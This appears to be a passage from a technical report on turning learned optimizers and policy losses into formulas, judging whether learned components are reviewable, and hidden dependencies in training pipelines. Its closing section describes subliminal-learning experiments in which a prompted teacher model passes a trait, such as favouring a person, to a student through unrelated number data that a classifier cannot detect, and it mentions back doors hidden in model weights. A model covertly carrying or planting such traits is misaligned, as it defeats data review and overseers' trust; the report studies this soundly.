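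*Symbolic Learning to Optimize* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) first tested the method on optimizers with known formulas. It recovered plain gradient descent exactly. For momentum with a factor of 0.6, the last five gradients should have weights of 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.13, and the method found 1, 0.6, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.12, plus a small extra term ($R^2 = 0.97$). For Adam, $R^2$ was 0.89 in this test but only 0.25 and 0.31 on two smaller problems. A poor fit therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned something complicated, because the method also fits some known formulas badly.

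### An LSTM optimizer in one line

The same team then distilled an early learned optimizer, an LSTM that processes each weight separately. A plain formula lacks an LSTM's memory, so they gave it the 20 most recent gradients instead. One result, from an optimizer that had practised on small digit classifiers, was

$$\Delta\phi_t = 0.013\,e^{-0.835\,\text{asinh}(t)}\left(\text{erfc}\Big(\sinh(g_t)+\sum_{i=0}^{19}c_i\tanh(g_{t-i})\Big)-1\right)$$

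where $t$ is the step number, $g_t$ the latest gradient and each $c_i$ a fixed coefficient.

The part before the large brackets is a decaying step size. It falls from 0.013 at the start to about 0.001 after 10 steps and 0.00016 after 100. The sum works like momentum, with a separate coefficient for each past gradient, and tanh limits each gradient's contribution to the size of its coefficient. The outer function, erfc minus 1, maps the total into the range from 1 to −1. A total of 0.1 gives −0.11 and a total of 3 gives almost exactly −1, so a total thirty times as large changes the weight only about nine times as much.

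Anyone who knows optimizers will recognise these mechanisms, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues had also found by probing networks. But the paper omits the values of the 20 coefficients, so a reader can't calculate an update from the printed equation. The fit was also weak for this type of optimizer, with $R^2$ values of 0.46 and 0.54 on two problems. A version with better meta-training reached a loss of 0.19 on a test problem, while its formula did worse, at 0.33.

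Zheng and colleagues had more success with an LSTM whose inputs were mostly Adam-style quantities. Its formula was a weighted sum of recent inputs, each limited by a tanh. The formula had an $R^2$ of 0.88 and a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.08 for the network. Its form stayed the same when they changed the practice problem, whereas the plain LSTM gave a very different formula each time. The hand-written inputs had left the network a simpler function to learn, so there was less to distil.

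After more tuning of its coefficients, the formula trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23.5 million weights, to 95.40% accuracy on a set of small photographs. This is practically a tie with stochastic gradient descent, which reached 95.31% with the best of twelve settings, and the team had tuned the formula on the same task for up to 20 hours. The formula also beat AdamW by at least 0.9 points on each of six language tasks, but both optimizers used the same learning rate, and later comparisons with Lion showed that shared settings can make a comparison unfair.

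Accuracy depended heavily on the formula's length. Formulas that scored 10, 100 and 200 on the program's complexity scale led to accuracies of 93.5%, 95.4% and 12.0%. The last figure is close to guessing, since there were ten categories. The fit to the network also rose and then fell as formulas grew, so the longest one had probably fitted chance patterns in the recordings.

Distilling a network into a formula can be useful even if nobody uses the formula, because you can't tell from a network's weights how simple its behaviour is. After finding a simple formula for one optimizer, the team shrank the optimizer's network, and the smaller version did at least as well.

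### A policy loss read from a chart

People can also do the distillation by hand. PPO limits how much a policy changes in one round of training. It uses the ratio $r$ of an action's new probability to its old one, and the action's advantage $A$. If $A$ is positive, PPO removes the incentive to raise the probability further once $r$ passes about 1.2. If $A$ is negative, PPO removes the incentive to lower the probability further once $r$ drops below about 0.8.

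In *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), Lu, Kuba and colleagues replaced this limit with a small neural network that outputs a penalty. They meta-trained the network on a simulated four-legged robot and called the result learnt policy optimisation (LPO). LPO is much narrower in scope than DiscoRL, since its network supplies only one term of the loss.

That term depends only on $r$ and $A$, so the whole function fits on a flat chart. The researchers coloured each point by whether training would push the action's probability up or down, picked out two features, and wrote a formula with both:

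$$f = \begin{cases} \text{ReLU}\big(x - 2\tanh(x/2)\big), & x=(r-1)A, \quad A \ge 0\\ \text{ReLU}\big(x - 0.6\tanh(x/0.6)\big), & x=A\log r, \quad A<0\end{cases}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training maximises $rA - f$. The new rule is called discovered policy optimisation (DPO) and is unrelated to the language-model method with the same initials.

Suppose an action has an advantage of 1 and training has already raised its probability to 1.5 times its old value. PPO would give no incentive to raise it further, but DPO keeps 94% of the original incentive, and still keeps 42% if the probability has tripled. For an action with an advantage of −1, DPO lowers the probability until it reaches about 56% of its old value, and below that pushes it back up. This stops the agent from abandoning actions too early when they only look bad.

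The chart also contained sharp spikes near $r = 1$. Adding them to the formula did not improve training, so Lu and colleagues left them out as probable side effects of the network's design. DPO therefore omits part of the network's behaviour, so its training results matter more than how closely it fits the network. It matched LPO and beat PPO on most of the simulated robot tasks, although the researchers had not tuned its other settings for those tasks. They warn that the learned rule may rely on details of the PPO program they built it on.

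They also proved that $f$ is never negative and that both $f$ and its slope are zero at $r = 1$. Under an existing theory, these conditions guarantee that a perfectly executed update doesn't make the policy worse. Real training only approximates such updates, but the formula makes the conditions easy to check with algebra.

### Networks, formulas and model-written code compared

The broadest comparison is by Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* They took meta-trained networks for several components and tried to copy each one into a network of the same size, a network with layers half as wide, and a formula. Separately, they asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025, to write code for the same job, starting from a known algorithm.

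The components were a simple optimizer, a more elaborate one called OPEN, LPO, and the learned policy gradient (the forerunner of DiscoRL). OPEN's extra inputs include how far training has progressed and how inactive a neuron is. The table compares each method with the original network, both on the meta-training tasks and on new ones.

| Component | Copied into a network | Turned into a formula | Written by a language model |
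|---|---|---|---|
| LPO (2 quantities, in several transformed versions) | Similar, often slightly better on new tasks | Similar, often slightly better on new tasks | Worst on training tasks, best on new ones |
| Simple optimizer (8 inputs) | Did not repair a bad original | Struggled | Best on both |
| OPEN without memory (20 inputs) | Same-size copy slightly better on new tasks in one case | Failed | Failed |
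| OPEN with memory | Poor | Not tried | Better on new tasks |
| Learned policy gradient, with memory (19 inputs) | Better on average, but uncertain | Not tried | Not tried |

Goldie and colleagues also rated the methods on cost and readability. Samples are interactions with games or simulators.

| Method | Samples | Time to create | Time to run | Readability | Handling of complex components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
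| Original network | Many | Slow | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Same-size copy | No extra | Slow | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Smaller copy | No extra | Medium | Medium | Bad | Good |
| Formula | No extra | Medium to slow | Fast | Medium | Bad |
| Language model's code | Few | Fast | Fast | Good | Medium |

The team fitted the copies and formulas to artificial inputs, so they need no extra samples, but the original network still has to be trained. The readability ratings are subjective. The team meta-trained each component only once, so luck may explain some of the smaller differences.

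The language model's good results on new tasks deserve still less weight because its optimizers used a learning rate tuned separately for every task, including the new ones. The networks did not have this tuning. The language model also depended heavily on its starting algorithm, because it tried only tens of programs, far too few to build a good one from nothing. In one printed conversation, it started from PPO, which scored 0.970. Its first proposal crashed, the corrected version scored 0.975, and the next two scored 0.941 and 0.630. The team chose the corrected version for the robot task. For OPEN with memory, the best program was very similar to Adam, its starting point, and later attempts to use more of the inputs made it much worse. The learned policy gradient uses outputs with no assigned meaning, so there was no suitable written algorithm to start from. A newer language model might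 do better with OPEN's 20 inputs, but the need for a good starting algorithm may be harder to remove.

PySR, the symbolic regression program in this study, can pick a formula by balancing accuracy against length. The team consistently got better training results when they chose the most accurate formula regardless of length. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that their best-fitting formula gave the best training results. Shorter formulas, which reviewers would prefer to read, tend to perform worse.

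Readable code can still behave in surprising ways. One penalty that o3-mini wrote for LPO multiplies a positive factor by the advantage and replaces any negative result with zero. The penalty is therefore zero whenever the advantage is negative, so it does not limit how far training can then lower the action's probability. A reader can see this from two lines of code, although the comment beside them states only that they "enforce non-negativity".

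### Too many inputs, too much memory

To replace a network that has memory, a formula needs past inputs as variables. Zheng and colleagues needed only 20 variables because their LSTM received one gradient per step. The learned policy gradient has 19 inputs, so a window of 20 steps would need 380 variables. A formula that used each variable once would need 379 operations to join them, for a total of 759 symbols, while Goldie and colleagues capped their optimizer formulas at 60. Raising the cap would not have solved the problem, because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length. OPEN with memory would be even harder to convert, because it can carry information across tens of thousands of steps.

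Even without memory, 20 inputs were too many for the conversion to produce a working formula. The formula for OPEN after training on the robot task simplifies to −0.0004 plus random noise. Apart from the noise, its only input is the size of one momentum average, which slightly changes the amount of noise. Reversing every gradient would not change the update, so the formula can't work as an optimizer.

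Formulas that use more inputs can also be hard to read because random search leaves needlessly complicated expressions in them. One formula for the simple optimizer divides by `sin(cos(relu(-0.06)))`, which looks like a mechanism but is just the number 0.84. A reviewer has to simplify such expressions or remove them, as people did with Lion.

Dividing a network into parts makes the search for a formula easier. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) describes a general tool for distilling parts of networks into formulas. It explains that if a calculation combines two unknown functions with 1,000 candidate formulas each, fitting them together means considering a million pairs, while fitting them separately means considering 2,000 formulas. Separate fitting works only if the network keeps the functions in separate parts. The tool recovered the correct force laws from networks that had this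 structure and had learned how particles interact.

They also replaced up to seven layers of a language model with formulas. The model ran 2% to 19% faster but became worse at predicting text. Nearly all of this loss came from compressing the layers' many inputs and outputs so that symbolic regression could handle them, not from the formulas themselves. The compression also relies on numbers fitted to data, so the formulas alone don't fully describe the layers.

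The same obstacle would apply to text filters and reward models, because their inputs are whole documents or answers rather than a few meaningful quantities. None of these studies covers either kind of model. Tan and colleagues did distil formulas from networks that classify rows of a table, but each formula covers only inputs similar to one chosen example. A comparable formula for a data filter might help explain why the filter rejected a particular page, but would not predict its decisions on the rest of the web. Developers can train a small fastText classifier to copy a larger one, but the copy is still a set of learned weights rather than a formula.

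### Good fits and unusual inputs

A high $R^2$ shows that a formula matches the network on inputs like those in the recordings. One of the tests by Zheng and colleagues shows how little this can say about other inputs. The true rule was

$$g_t^2 + g_{t-1} + 2g_{t-2} + e^{g_{t-4}}$$

and the program's answer, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, replaced the last term with $1.0007 + g_{t-4}$. If $g_{t-4}$ is 0.1 and the other gradients are zero, the rule gives 1.105 and the formula 1.101. If $g_{t-4}$ is 3, the rule gives 20.1 and the formula 4.0.

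Simplified networks can diverge from their originals in the same way. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to match brackets, then compressed part of their internal calculations to as few as four dimensions. On familiar bracket patterns, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, it often went wrong, while the original was still almost perfect. A different simplification slightly outperformed the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. Neither simplified model was a formula, but the experiment shows that a simplified copy can do better or worse than the original on unfamiliar inputs, so a reviewer can't treat the copy's performance as an upper or lower limit on the original's.

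Distilling a network into a formula sometimes corrects the network's mistakes. Tan and colleagues trained a network on a single path of a chaotic system. The network predicted that path better than the formula distilled from it, but the formula was much more accurate over 200 new paths. Goldie and colleagues did not find this benefit for learning algorithms in general, and concluded that formulas are unlikely to improve performance. The results may differ because the chaotic system follows short equations, while a good update rule may not.

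How much a mismatch between the formula and the network matters depends on which one the developer runs. If the formula replaces the network, the developer can judge it by its own behaviour, and DPO shows that an inexact copy can work well. If the network stays in the pipeline and the formula only explains it, every mismatch is a possible error in the explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that failing to find a dangerous mechanism in a simplified stand-in doesn't show that the original lacks it. It suggests interchange interventions, which swap internal values between runs to check whether the original and the stand-in respond the same way.

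For an optimizer, a reviewer would also have to compare complete training runs, because each update changes the next gradient and small errors can build up. The runs should include larger models and later stages of training than the recordings covered. Two of the optimizer formulas that Goldie and colleagues tested produced invalid numbers on new tasks. Measuring how well the formulas fit the original inputs would not have revealed this.

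With only the formula, a reviewer can check what happens when the inputs are zero or very large, or when the gradients are reversed. Such checks would have exposed the problem with OPEN's formula immediately. Algebra can also reveal that a formula has lost a property the network had by design. LPO's theoretical guarantee requires its penalty to have a slope of zero at $r = 1$. One published formula for the penalty, from training on simplified Atari games, has a slope of about 0.57 there when the advantage is 1. The guarantee therefore no longer applies, although the formula trained agents about as well as the network did.

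## How can one tell reviewable code from an opaque learned artifact?

Sorting components into "code" and "models" by their appearance misclassifies both distilled formulas and rubrics for language-model judges. A reader can use algebra to check a formula distilled from a network, even though a machine produced it and fitted its constants. A person writes every word of a judge's rubric, but nobody can tell from the words what score an answer will get.

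### Maker, form and understanding

Who made a component, what form it takes, and whether a reader can understand it are separate properties, though people often confuse them. An automated search found Borg's scoring formula, which is short, readable text. People can also make unreadable numbers, and the trading firm Jane Street describes an example in *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* Its staff designed a network that outputs 0 for almost every input and published all the weights as a puzzle, but someone who opened the file would see only numbers. They engineered the network so that solvers could not find the answer by brute force, and at first they weren't sure that anyone could solve it.

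### Five tests

No published standard appears to offer tests for telling reviewable code from an opaque learned artifact. The five tests below combine ideas from software licensing, interpretability research and ordinary code review.

- Prediction: can a reader tell from the text what the component will do with new inputs?
- Change: do developers alter it by editing it or by retraining it?
- Reasons: does each constant have a stated reason?
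- Specification: is there an independent statement of the right output to check it against?
- Share: how much of its behaviour sits in fitted numbers?

A reader of reviewable code should be able to predict how it treats whole groups of inputs without working through each one. Being able to calculate a single output is not enough, because a person with enough paper could do that for a neural network by hand. The punctuation rule invented at the start passes this test, since anyone can see that it discards every page without punctuation.

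The share is hard to measure directly, but a reader can get a sense of it by asking what would still be guaranteed if all the fitted numbers were replaced with arbitrary ones. A trained data filter would be guaranteed only to return some score. With Celo2, no update would exceed a certain typical size, because written code sets that size.

A component is reviewable if a reader can predict its behavior, and learned if a large enough share of it came from training. A component can be both. The other tests matter for maintenance. A programmer who edits one line of code can usually work out what else will change, while retraining may change everything at once. A constant with no stated reason is hard to update when circumstances change. Without a specification, a reviewer can describe what a component does but can't judge whether it is correct.

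### Muon's three constants

Muon, a hand-written optimizer used in several large training runs, contains three numbers that look arbitrary: 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315. They are the defaults in PyTorch's version of Muon, so many programmers use them without choosing them.

They belong to the Newton-Schulz step, which evens out the strengths of the different directions in a proposed update. After the program has scaled the update so that every strength $u$ lies between 0 and 1, one round computes

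$$q(u) = 3.4445\,u - 4.7750\,u^3 + 2.0315\,u^5$$

and Muon repeats this five times. Ideally, every strength would end up at exactly 1.

*Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) sets out the classical version, which has the constants 15/8, −10/8 and 3/8. These are the only three numbers that keep a strength of 1 at 1 and make both the slope and the curvature there zero, so small errors near 1 almost vanish in the next round. But weak directions grow slowly, by a factor of at most 15/8 in one round and about 23 in five.

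Muon's constants have a looser justification. Jordan found them by gradient descent, with a preference for steep curves, according to *Squeezing 1-2% Efficiency Gains Out of Muon by Optimizing the Newton-Schulz Coefficients* (Cesista, YouJiacheng and Jordan, 2025). A comment in the Muon source code of NequIP, a package for modelling atoms, explains that a steep slope at zero saves rounds, and that increasing the slope was worthwhile even past the point where the strengths stop settling at 1. *Constant Step Sizes for Muon-Type Spectral Optimizers on Strongly Convex Quadratics* (2026) calculates that five rounds with these constants multiply a very weak direction by up to 485.

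A direction that starts at 0.1 goes to 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. The second round brings it almost exactly to the right value, but the third moves it away again. According to the code comment, this doesn't hurt the trained model.

Gradient descent produced these numbers, as it produces the weights of a network, but there are only three of them, so a mathematician can check every possible input. *Convergence of Practical Muon with Finite Newton-Schulz Iterations and Nesterov Momentum* (2026) does this using the exact decimals. A strength below 0.68 can't shrink, and once it lies between 0.68 and 1.25, it stays there in every later round. From any strength between 0 and 1.25, one round can produce at most about 1.20.

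This analysis is more accurate than the code comment, which describes the final strengths as spread roughly evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. None can exceed about 1.20, and a direction that starts at 0.001 reaches only about 0.47 in five rounds. A reader can confirm both points with a calculator.

The number of decimals in a constant is a poor guide to whether there is a reason for its value. Polar Express, a newer method for the same step, uses different constants in each round. They solve a stated mathematical problem: minimizing the worst-case error at each round. *On MUON optimization* (2026) lists them, and the first, 8.156554524902461, looks like a learned weight. The practical version also adds some adjustments for numerical stability that the method's theorems don't cover.

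The better-justified constants also did slightly better in tests. *The Polar Express* (2025) tested the methods on a random matrix with strengths from a millionth to 1. After 11 rounds, Muon's original constants had stalled at an error of about 0.3, while a well-tuned Polar Express was already very accurate. In a training experiment that used five rounds for each set of constants, the best final loss was 3.588 with Polar Express, 3.639 with the original constants, and 4.197 with AdamW.

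Some reasons are not mathematical. Cesista and colleagues published a script that searches for separate constants for each round. One part of its loss keeps strengths from changing sign, another keeps them from blowing up, and a third serves "aesthetics". A reviewer who dislikes the third can delete it and run the search again. It is much harder to remove a preference that a network learned from its training data.

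*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the model's Chinese developer, describes a leading pipeline that uses Muon to update most parts of the model, with ten Newton-Schulz rounds in two distinct stages. The limits were proven for a single set of constants repeated every round, so a reviewer would have to check them again for any schedule that changes the constants.

### Eight hard cases

The verdicts below are judgements, and several would change with the size of the component.

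| Component | Prediction | Change | Reasons | Specification | Share in fitted numbers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon's constants | Yes, with proven limits | Editing or a short search | One shared goal | Yes, strengths near 1 | Three numbers | Reviewable |
| Tokenizer merge list | Yes, by looking things up | Recounting a corpus | Only a count | In part | Nearly all | Learned, mostly reviewable |
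| Mixture weights from a regression | Yes | Editing or refitting | Only in the experiment records | No | A few numbers | Reviewable setting, learned justification |
| Linear text classifier | Phrase by phrase | Retraining | No | No | Nearly all | Learned, barely reviewable |
| Small decision tree exported as code | Yes | Refitting | Only a fit to timings | Yes, the timings | Nearly all | Learned and reviewable |
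| Rubric prompt | No | Editing, or changing the judge | For the criteria only | Loosely, the criteria | Nearly all, in the judge | Learned, not reviewable |
| Long evolved program | Usually, with effort | Editing | Often missing | Depends on the task | Few | Reviewable once simplified |
| Large network | No | Retraining | No | Rarely | Nearly all | Learned, not reviewable |

A tokenizer splits text into the tokens that a language model works with. Many use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most common neighbouring pair. Suppose a corpus contains "low" five times, "newer" three times, "lower" twice and "lot" once. The pair "l" and "o" occurs eight times, more than any other, so the first merge creates "lo". The second creates "low", which occurs seven times, and the third creates "er", which occurs five times.

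The tokenizer splits a new word by applying the merges in order, so anyone with the list can work out that "slower" becomes "s", "low" and "er". Many tokenizers even have a partial specification, which is that the tokens must join back into exactly the original text. But each merge exists only because the pair was common in one corpus, and an edit can have side effects. If someone deletes the merge that creates "lo", the tokenizer can no longer make "low" either, and "slower" becomes five tokens. A target model trained with the old list would then receive its text in unfamiliar pieces.

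The prediction and share tests give different answers for tokenizers, because almost everything a merge list does comes from data, yet a reader can follow the list to work out how it will split a word. Real lists have tens of thousands of entries or more, so nobody will read one from start to finish, but a reviewer can check the words that matter for a particular question.

**Mixture weights.** Developers have to decide how much of each kind of text to train on. One method is to train many small models on different mixtures, fit a regression that predicts the loss from the mixture, and choose the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. Suppose the share of code is $c$ and the fitted curve is

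$$L(c) = 2.90 - 0.40\,c + 0.50\,c^2$$

The predicted loss is lowest at $c = 0.4$, so the developer writes "code: 0.4" in a configuration file. A reader can see that the pipeline will draw 40% of its text from code, but the file doesn't explain why, and the reason may be weak. The predicted loss is 2.820 at 40% and 2.825 at 30%, so if two identical runs typically differ by 0.01, the experiments can't show which is better. A reviewer needs the small models' results as well as the configuration file to find this out.

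The prediction test applies to what the component itself does. Nobody can predict how the target model will turn out, but that is equally true when someone picks the mixture by hand, so it would be a mistake to fail this setting for that reason.

A linear text classifier such as DCLM's uses simple arithmetic, but the score of a long page depends on too many numbers for a reader to predict. If a classifier used only 30 phrases, a reviewer could read the whole list and object to individual entries.

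Decision trees show the effect of size even more clearly. Here is an invented one for the question of whether to pad a matrix before multiplying it:

```python
def should_pad(rows, columns):
    if columns <= 1037.5:
        return False
    if rows <= 212.0:
        return False
    return True
```

The threshold of 1,037.5 columns suggests that a fitting program chose it, since a matrix can't have half a column and these programs often put a threshold halfway between two examples, here perhaps 1,027 and 1,048. The function is learned, but it is still reviewable. It pads only matrices with at least 213 rows and 1,038 columns, so its behavior is completely predictable, and an engineer can time some cases on either side of each limit. Editing the function by hand would also work, but the next refit may overwrite the change.

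A decision tree that applies 20 yes-or-no tests in a row can have more than a million different endings. Exported as code, it would contain only ordinary if-statements, but no reader could summarise what it does. It would therefore count as opaque, unlike the small tree, even though both are the same type of file.

A reader can easily see the reasons behind a rubric but can't reliably predict its behaviour from the text, because nearly all of that behaviour comes from the judge model's weights.

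A long evolved program can still be reviewable. A search produced the 143-line inlining rule for LLVM, so there may be nobody to ask why a given line is there. But the lines determine the output, and an engineer can edit one and follow the consequences. Raw search results are harder to review because many lines may do nothing, as in the search for Lion, and a reader can't safely skip a line until someone has shown that it has no effect.

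A large network fails every criterion for reviewable code except, sometimes, having a specification. For example, a network that learns to sort numbers has a perfect specification, since anyone can check whether its output is in order, but a network that scores the quality of writing has none.

### Where licences and regulators draw the line

Several institutions have had to draw a line nearby, each in order to decide something else.

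The GNU General Public License (GPL), a widely used free-software licence, requires people who distribute a program to supply its source code, which it defines as the preferred form for making changes. This is meant to let recipients change the program as easily as its developers can. The definition doesn't require that anyone understand the source. For the small decision tree, the preferred form is arguably the timings and the fitting script, because its developers would use those to change it, even though the exported code is readable. The definition is also awkward to apply when a program never had a form that was easier to change. A reader commenting on LWN's *Back to basics* (2025), a discussion of whether weights are software, raises the case of someone who types a program directly as machine code.

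The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also defined open-source AI. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* contrasts software that people can read and reliably rebuild with AI systems whose behaviour is often inexplicable. The Initiative expects open-source weights to come with the code that produced them and with information about the training data. The *Open Source AI Definition draft v 0.0.9* described this as enough detail for a skilled person to recreate a substantially equivalent system. The data itself is not always required, because the Initiative does not consider training data equivalent to source code. The definition also does not require anyone to explain a system's behaviour, so a network can meet it in full and still fail the prediction test completely.

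Debian, a free operating system built by volunteers, nearly adopted a stricter rule. Its *General Resolution: Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025) proposed keeping a model out of the main part of the system if it was released without its original training data or training program, even under a free licence. The debate was largely about what counts as the preferred form for modifying a model. In one message from the discussion (2025), a participant reports hearing from several people in machine learning that it is the weights, while another insists that it is the training data. Both answers make sense, since people fine-tune a model from its weights but need the data to undo a labelling mistake. Sam Johnston, quoted in *Re: A Different Take on AI*, wanted to settle the question by looking at what developers do, and predicted that some would use the data.

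Russ Allbery, a participant in the debate, argues in *Re: Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025) that, beyond what the GPL requires, source code should be open to audit and show how someone built the software. Weights allow some changes, he writes, but don't show what choices went into the labels. His view comes closest to the tests above, particularly on reasons. Debian never voted on the proposal. Allbery's reply, *Re: withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), records that Mo Zhou, who wrote the proposal, withdrew it because he thought the community was "underprepared".

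Debian has since dealt with the question of who wrote the code separately from the question of whether a model has source code. Its August 2026 *General Resolution: LLM usage in Debian* concerns contributions written with language models, and Slashdot's *Debian Decides* reports that contributors may use such tools "responsibly".

The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain which systems fall under the EU's AI Act. They distinguish systems that infer how to produce their outputs from those that only follow "rules defined solely by natural persons". A spam filter trained on labelled emails counts as an AI system under the guidelines, and a web-page quality classifier works in much the same way.

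This line puts some readable systems inside the definition of AI and leaves some learned ones outside it. The Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI, although they apply rules and facts that human experts supplied. It excludes some trained models that only speed up established optimisation methods, such as one that predicts network traffic to allocate a satellite's bandwidth. A learned scheduler in a data center looks similar, though the Commission wants each system assessed on its own features. The Commission treats many years of use as one sign that a system falls outside the definition, whether or not anyone can read the system.

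None of these distinctions can replace a technical review. A developer could satisfy the Open Source Initiative with a filter that nobody understands, or run a component whose behavior nobody can predict but which falls outside the AI Act's definition.

### Is large code any better?

As with learned artifacts, nobody fully understands a large codebase. No single person has read all of LLVM, and engineers regularly find bugs in programs that many people have reviewed. If code were reviewable only when someone understood all of it, hardly any important software would qualify.

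A million lines of tangled code is not reviewable just because it is text, and it should fail the prediction test. But reviewers rarely need to understand the whole program. An engineer can study LLVM's inlining rule separately because the rest of the compiler uses only its yes-or-no result. In a neural network, most weights can affect most outputs, so reviewers can seldom study one part separately.

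Allbery makes a related argument about tampering. He says back doors are hard to find even in source code, but having the source makes it possible to find them. He counts the training data as part of a model's source. Without it, reviewers have to reverse engineer the model, which he considers far harder. His example is a company that trains a model to praise its own products. He argues from experience rather than measurement, and there seems to be little direct evidence on how well reviewers predict the behaviour of large programs compared with large networks.

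Short code can also have properties that aren't obvious. Researchers took about a year to establish that Lion limits the size of each weight, but once they asked the question, they could use algebra to answer it for every run. Similar questions about VeLO mostly lead to more experiments.

### Small models under full inspection

Some trained models are so small that people can inspect them completely, which seems to undermine any distinction between code and weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tested how far such inspection can go with *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. The networks ARC studied most are trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

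The smallest of these that ARC describes has 10 weights and handles two numbers. From the weights alone, the researchers calculated that it should be wrong about once in 13,000 tries, very close to its measured error rate. They also built a version by hand, with every weight set to +1 or −1, that is never wrong. When the hand-built version is given 3 and then 5, its two hidden units hold 3 and 0 after the first number and 2 and 0 after the second. It then outputs 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so it correctly picks the first.

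Progress slows quickly after that.

| Weights | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | ARC's understanding | Hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Almost 100% | Full | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Incomplete | 99%, with more hidden units |

In the largest of the three networks, the researchers could explain 5 of the 16 hidden units. One tracks the largest number before the latest one. Most of the other 11 are too densely connected to each other to separate. Keane, a reader who tried to interpret the same network, found some of its comparisons but wrote that he did not understand all of it.

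ARC's standard for understanding is much stricter than a code reviewer's. It requires an estimate of the network's accuracy, deduced from its structure, that is at least as good as one from running the network on random examples with the same amount of computing. Many ordinary programs might also fail this standard, so the 432-weight network could still be reviewable for some purposes, such as checking how it handles a sequence in which only one number is positive.

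The objection is right that weights are not inherently opaque, and Muon's constants and the 10-weight network support it. But it doesn't apply to most learned components in real pipelines. DiscoRL's released rule has 754,778 numbers, about 1,700 times as many as the 432-weight network that ARC could not fully explain, and the small classifier behind FineWeb-Edu has about 110 million weights. How the numbers interact also matters. A merge list with 50,000 entries is easier to follow than the 432-weight network because a reader can look up the few merges that apply to a word, while the network's hidden units feed into one another again at every step.

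## What happens when trained components depend on one another?

Trained components often learn from one another's outputs, so a team that reviews each one separately can miss problems in the connections between them. The table shows an invented chain of such components and how much of it a code review would reveal.

| Link | Visible in the code | Not visible in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Model A scores a sample of web pages | The instructions and the name "model-a" | How A's weights process the instructions |
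| Classifier B learns to predict A's scores | The training script and the path to the scores | The scores and what B learned from them |
| B selects a corpus | The threshold | Which pages B drops |
| A developer trains model C on the corpus | The optimizer, settings and data path | How the dropped pages affect C |
| C scores pages for the next model, D | One changed name in a configuration file | C's connection to A |

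The first three links follow the recipe for FineWeb-Edu, which used Llama 3 70B as A. A reviewer could see the last link as a one-line change from `labeller: model-a` to `labeller: model-c`. That line doesn't show that A's scores determined which pages C learned from. That information belongs in C's lineage, the record of which models labelled, filtered, generated or graded the data behind it.

Suppose 70% of the good explanations on the web are formal and 30% are chatty. A gives the chatty ones lower scores, so B keeps 10% of the formal pages and only 5% of the chatty ones. Chatty pages then make up about 18% of the corpus. If C has the same bias when it scores the web for D, the share will be 18% again, so the error persists but does not grow. If training on mostly formal text has made C's bias stronger, and only 2.5% of chatty pages pass, their share falls to about 10%, even though the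 code is identical in both cases.

### Entanglement, correction cascades and undeclared consumers

In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described how connections like these make trained systems expensive to maintain. Their paper, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, draws more on experience than on experiments and predates large language models, but its main warnings apply to today's pipelines.

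Entanglement means that a change to one part of a trained system can alter how all the others behave. A better component can therefore make the whole system worse. Suppose a pipeline keeps a page only if two classifiers accept it, and each wrongly accepts 20% of junk pages. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of the junk gets through. A developer then replaces the second classifier with one that accepts only 10% of the junk, but the first classifier also accepts every one of those pages. The share of junk that gets through rises from 4% to 10%.

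A correction cascade begins when a team trains a second model to correct a model's errors instead of fixing that model. For example, a grader might give long answers 2 points too many, so the team adds a small model that learns to subtract 2 points from them. If someone later retrains the grader and removes the error, the small model still subtracts 2 points, and a long answer that deserves 6 gets 4. When several corrections are stacked, almost any improvement to the grader can make the final scores worse, so the team may be better off leaving a known fault alone.

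An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the model's maintainers knowing. For example, another team might find classifier B's scores in a file next to the corpus and use them to choose pages as sources for reinforcement-learning questions. When B's owners retrain it, the other team's questions change even though the team hasn't edited its code.

Sculley and colleagues note that compilers can trace which code depends on which, while comparable tools for data were far less common. They suggest restricting access to a model's outputs so that users have to identify themselves, and using a frozen copy of any changing input until someone has checked the new version. However, frozen copies go out of date, and somebody has to maintain them.

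### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs have nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment in four steps:

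1. They gave a model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) to love a particular animal. This model was the teacher.
2. The teacher continued 30,000 sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter removed badly formatted sequences, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on those numbers and asked for its favourite animal.

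A control student was trained on numbers that the model had written without the special prompt. With Qwen2.5-7B, the results broadly matched the original paper's. The team also tried people instead of animals, and in one case the student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student.

Inspecting the training data would probably not have revealed the trait. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's number sequences from the control sequences, and it scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5.

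The effect was weaker, though, in Google's Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Even with Qwen, students trained on numbers from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named that animal less often than the control student did.

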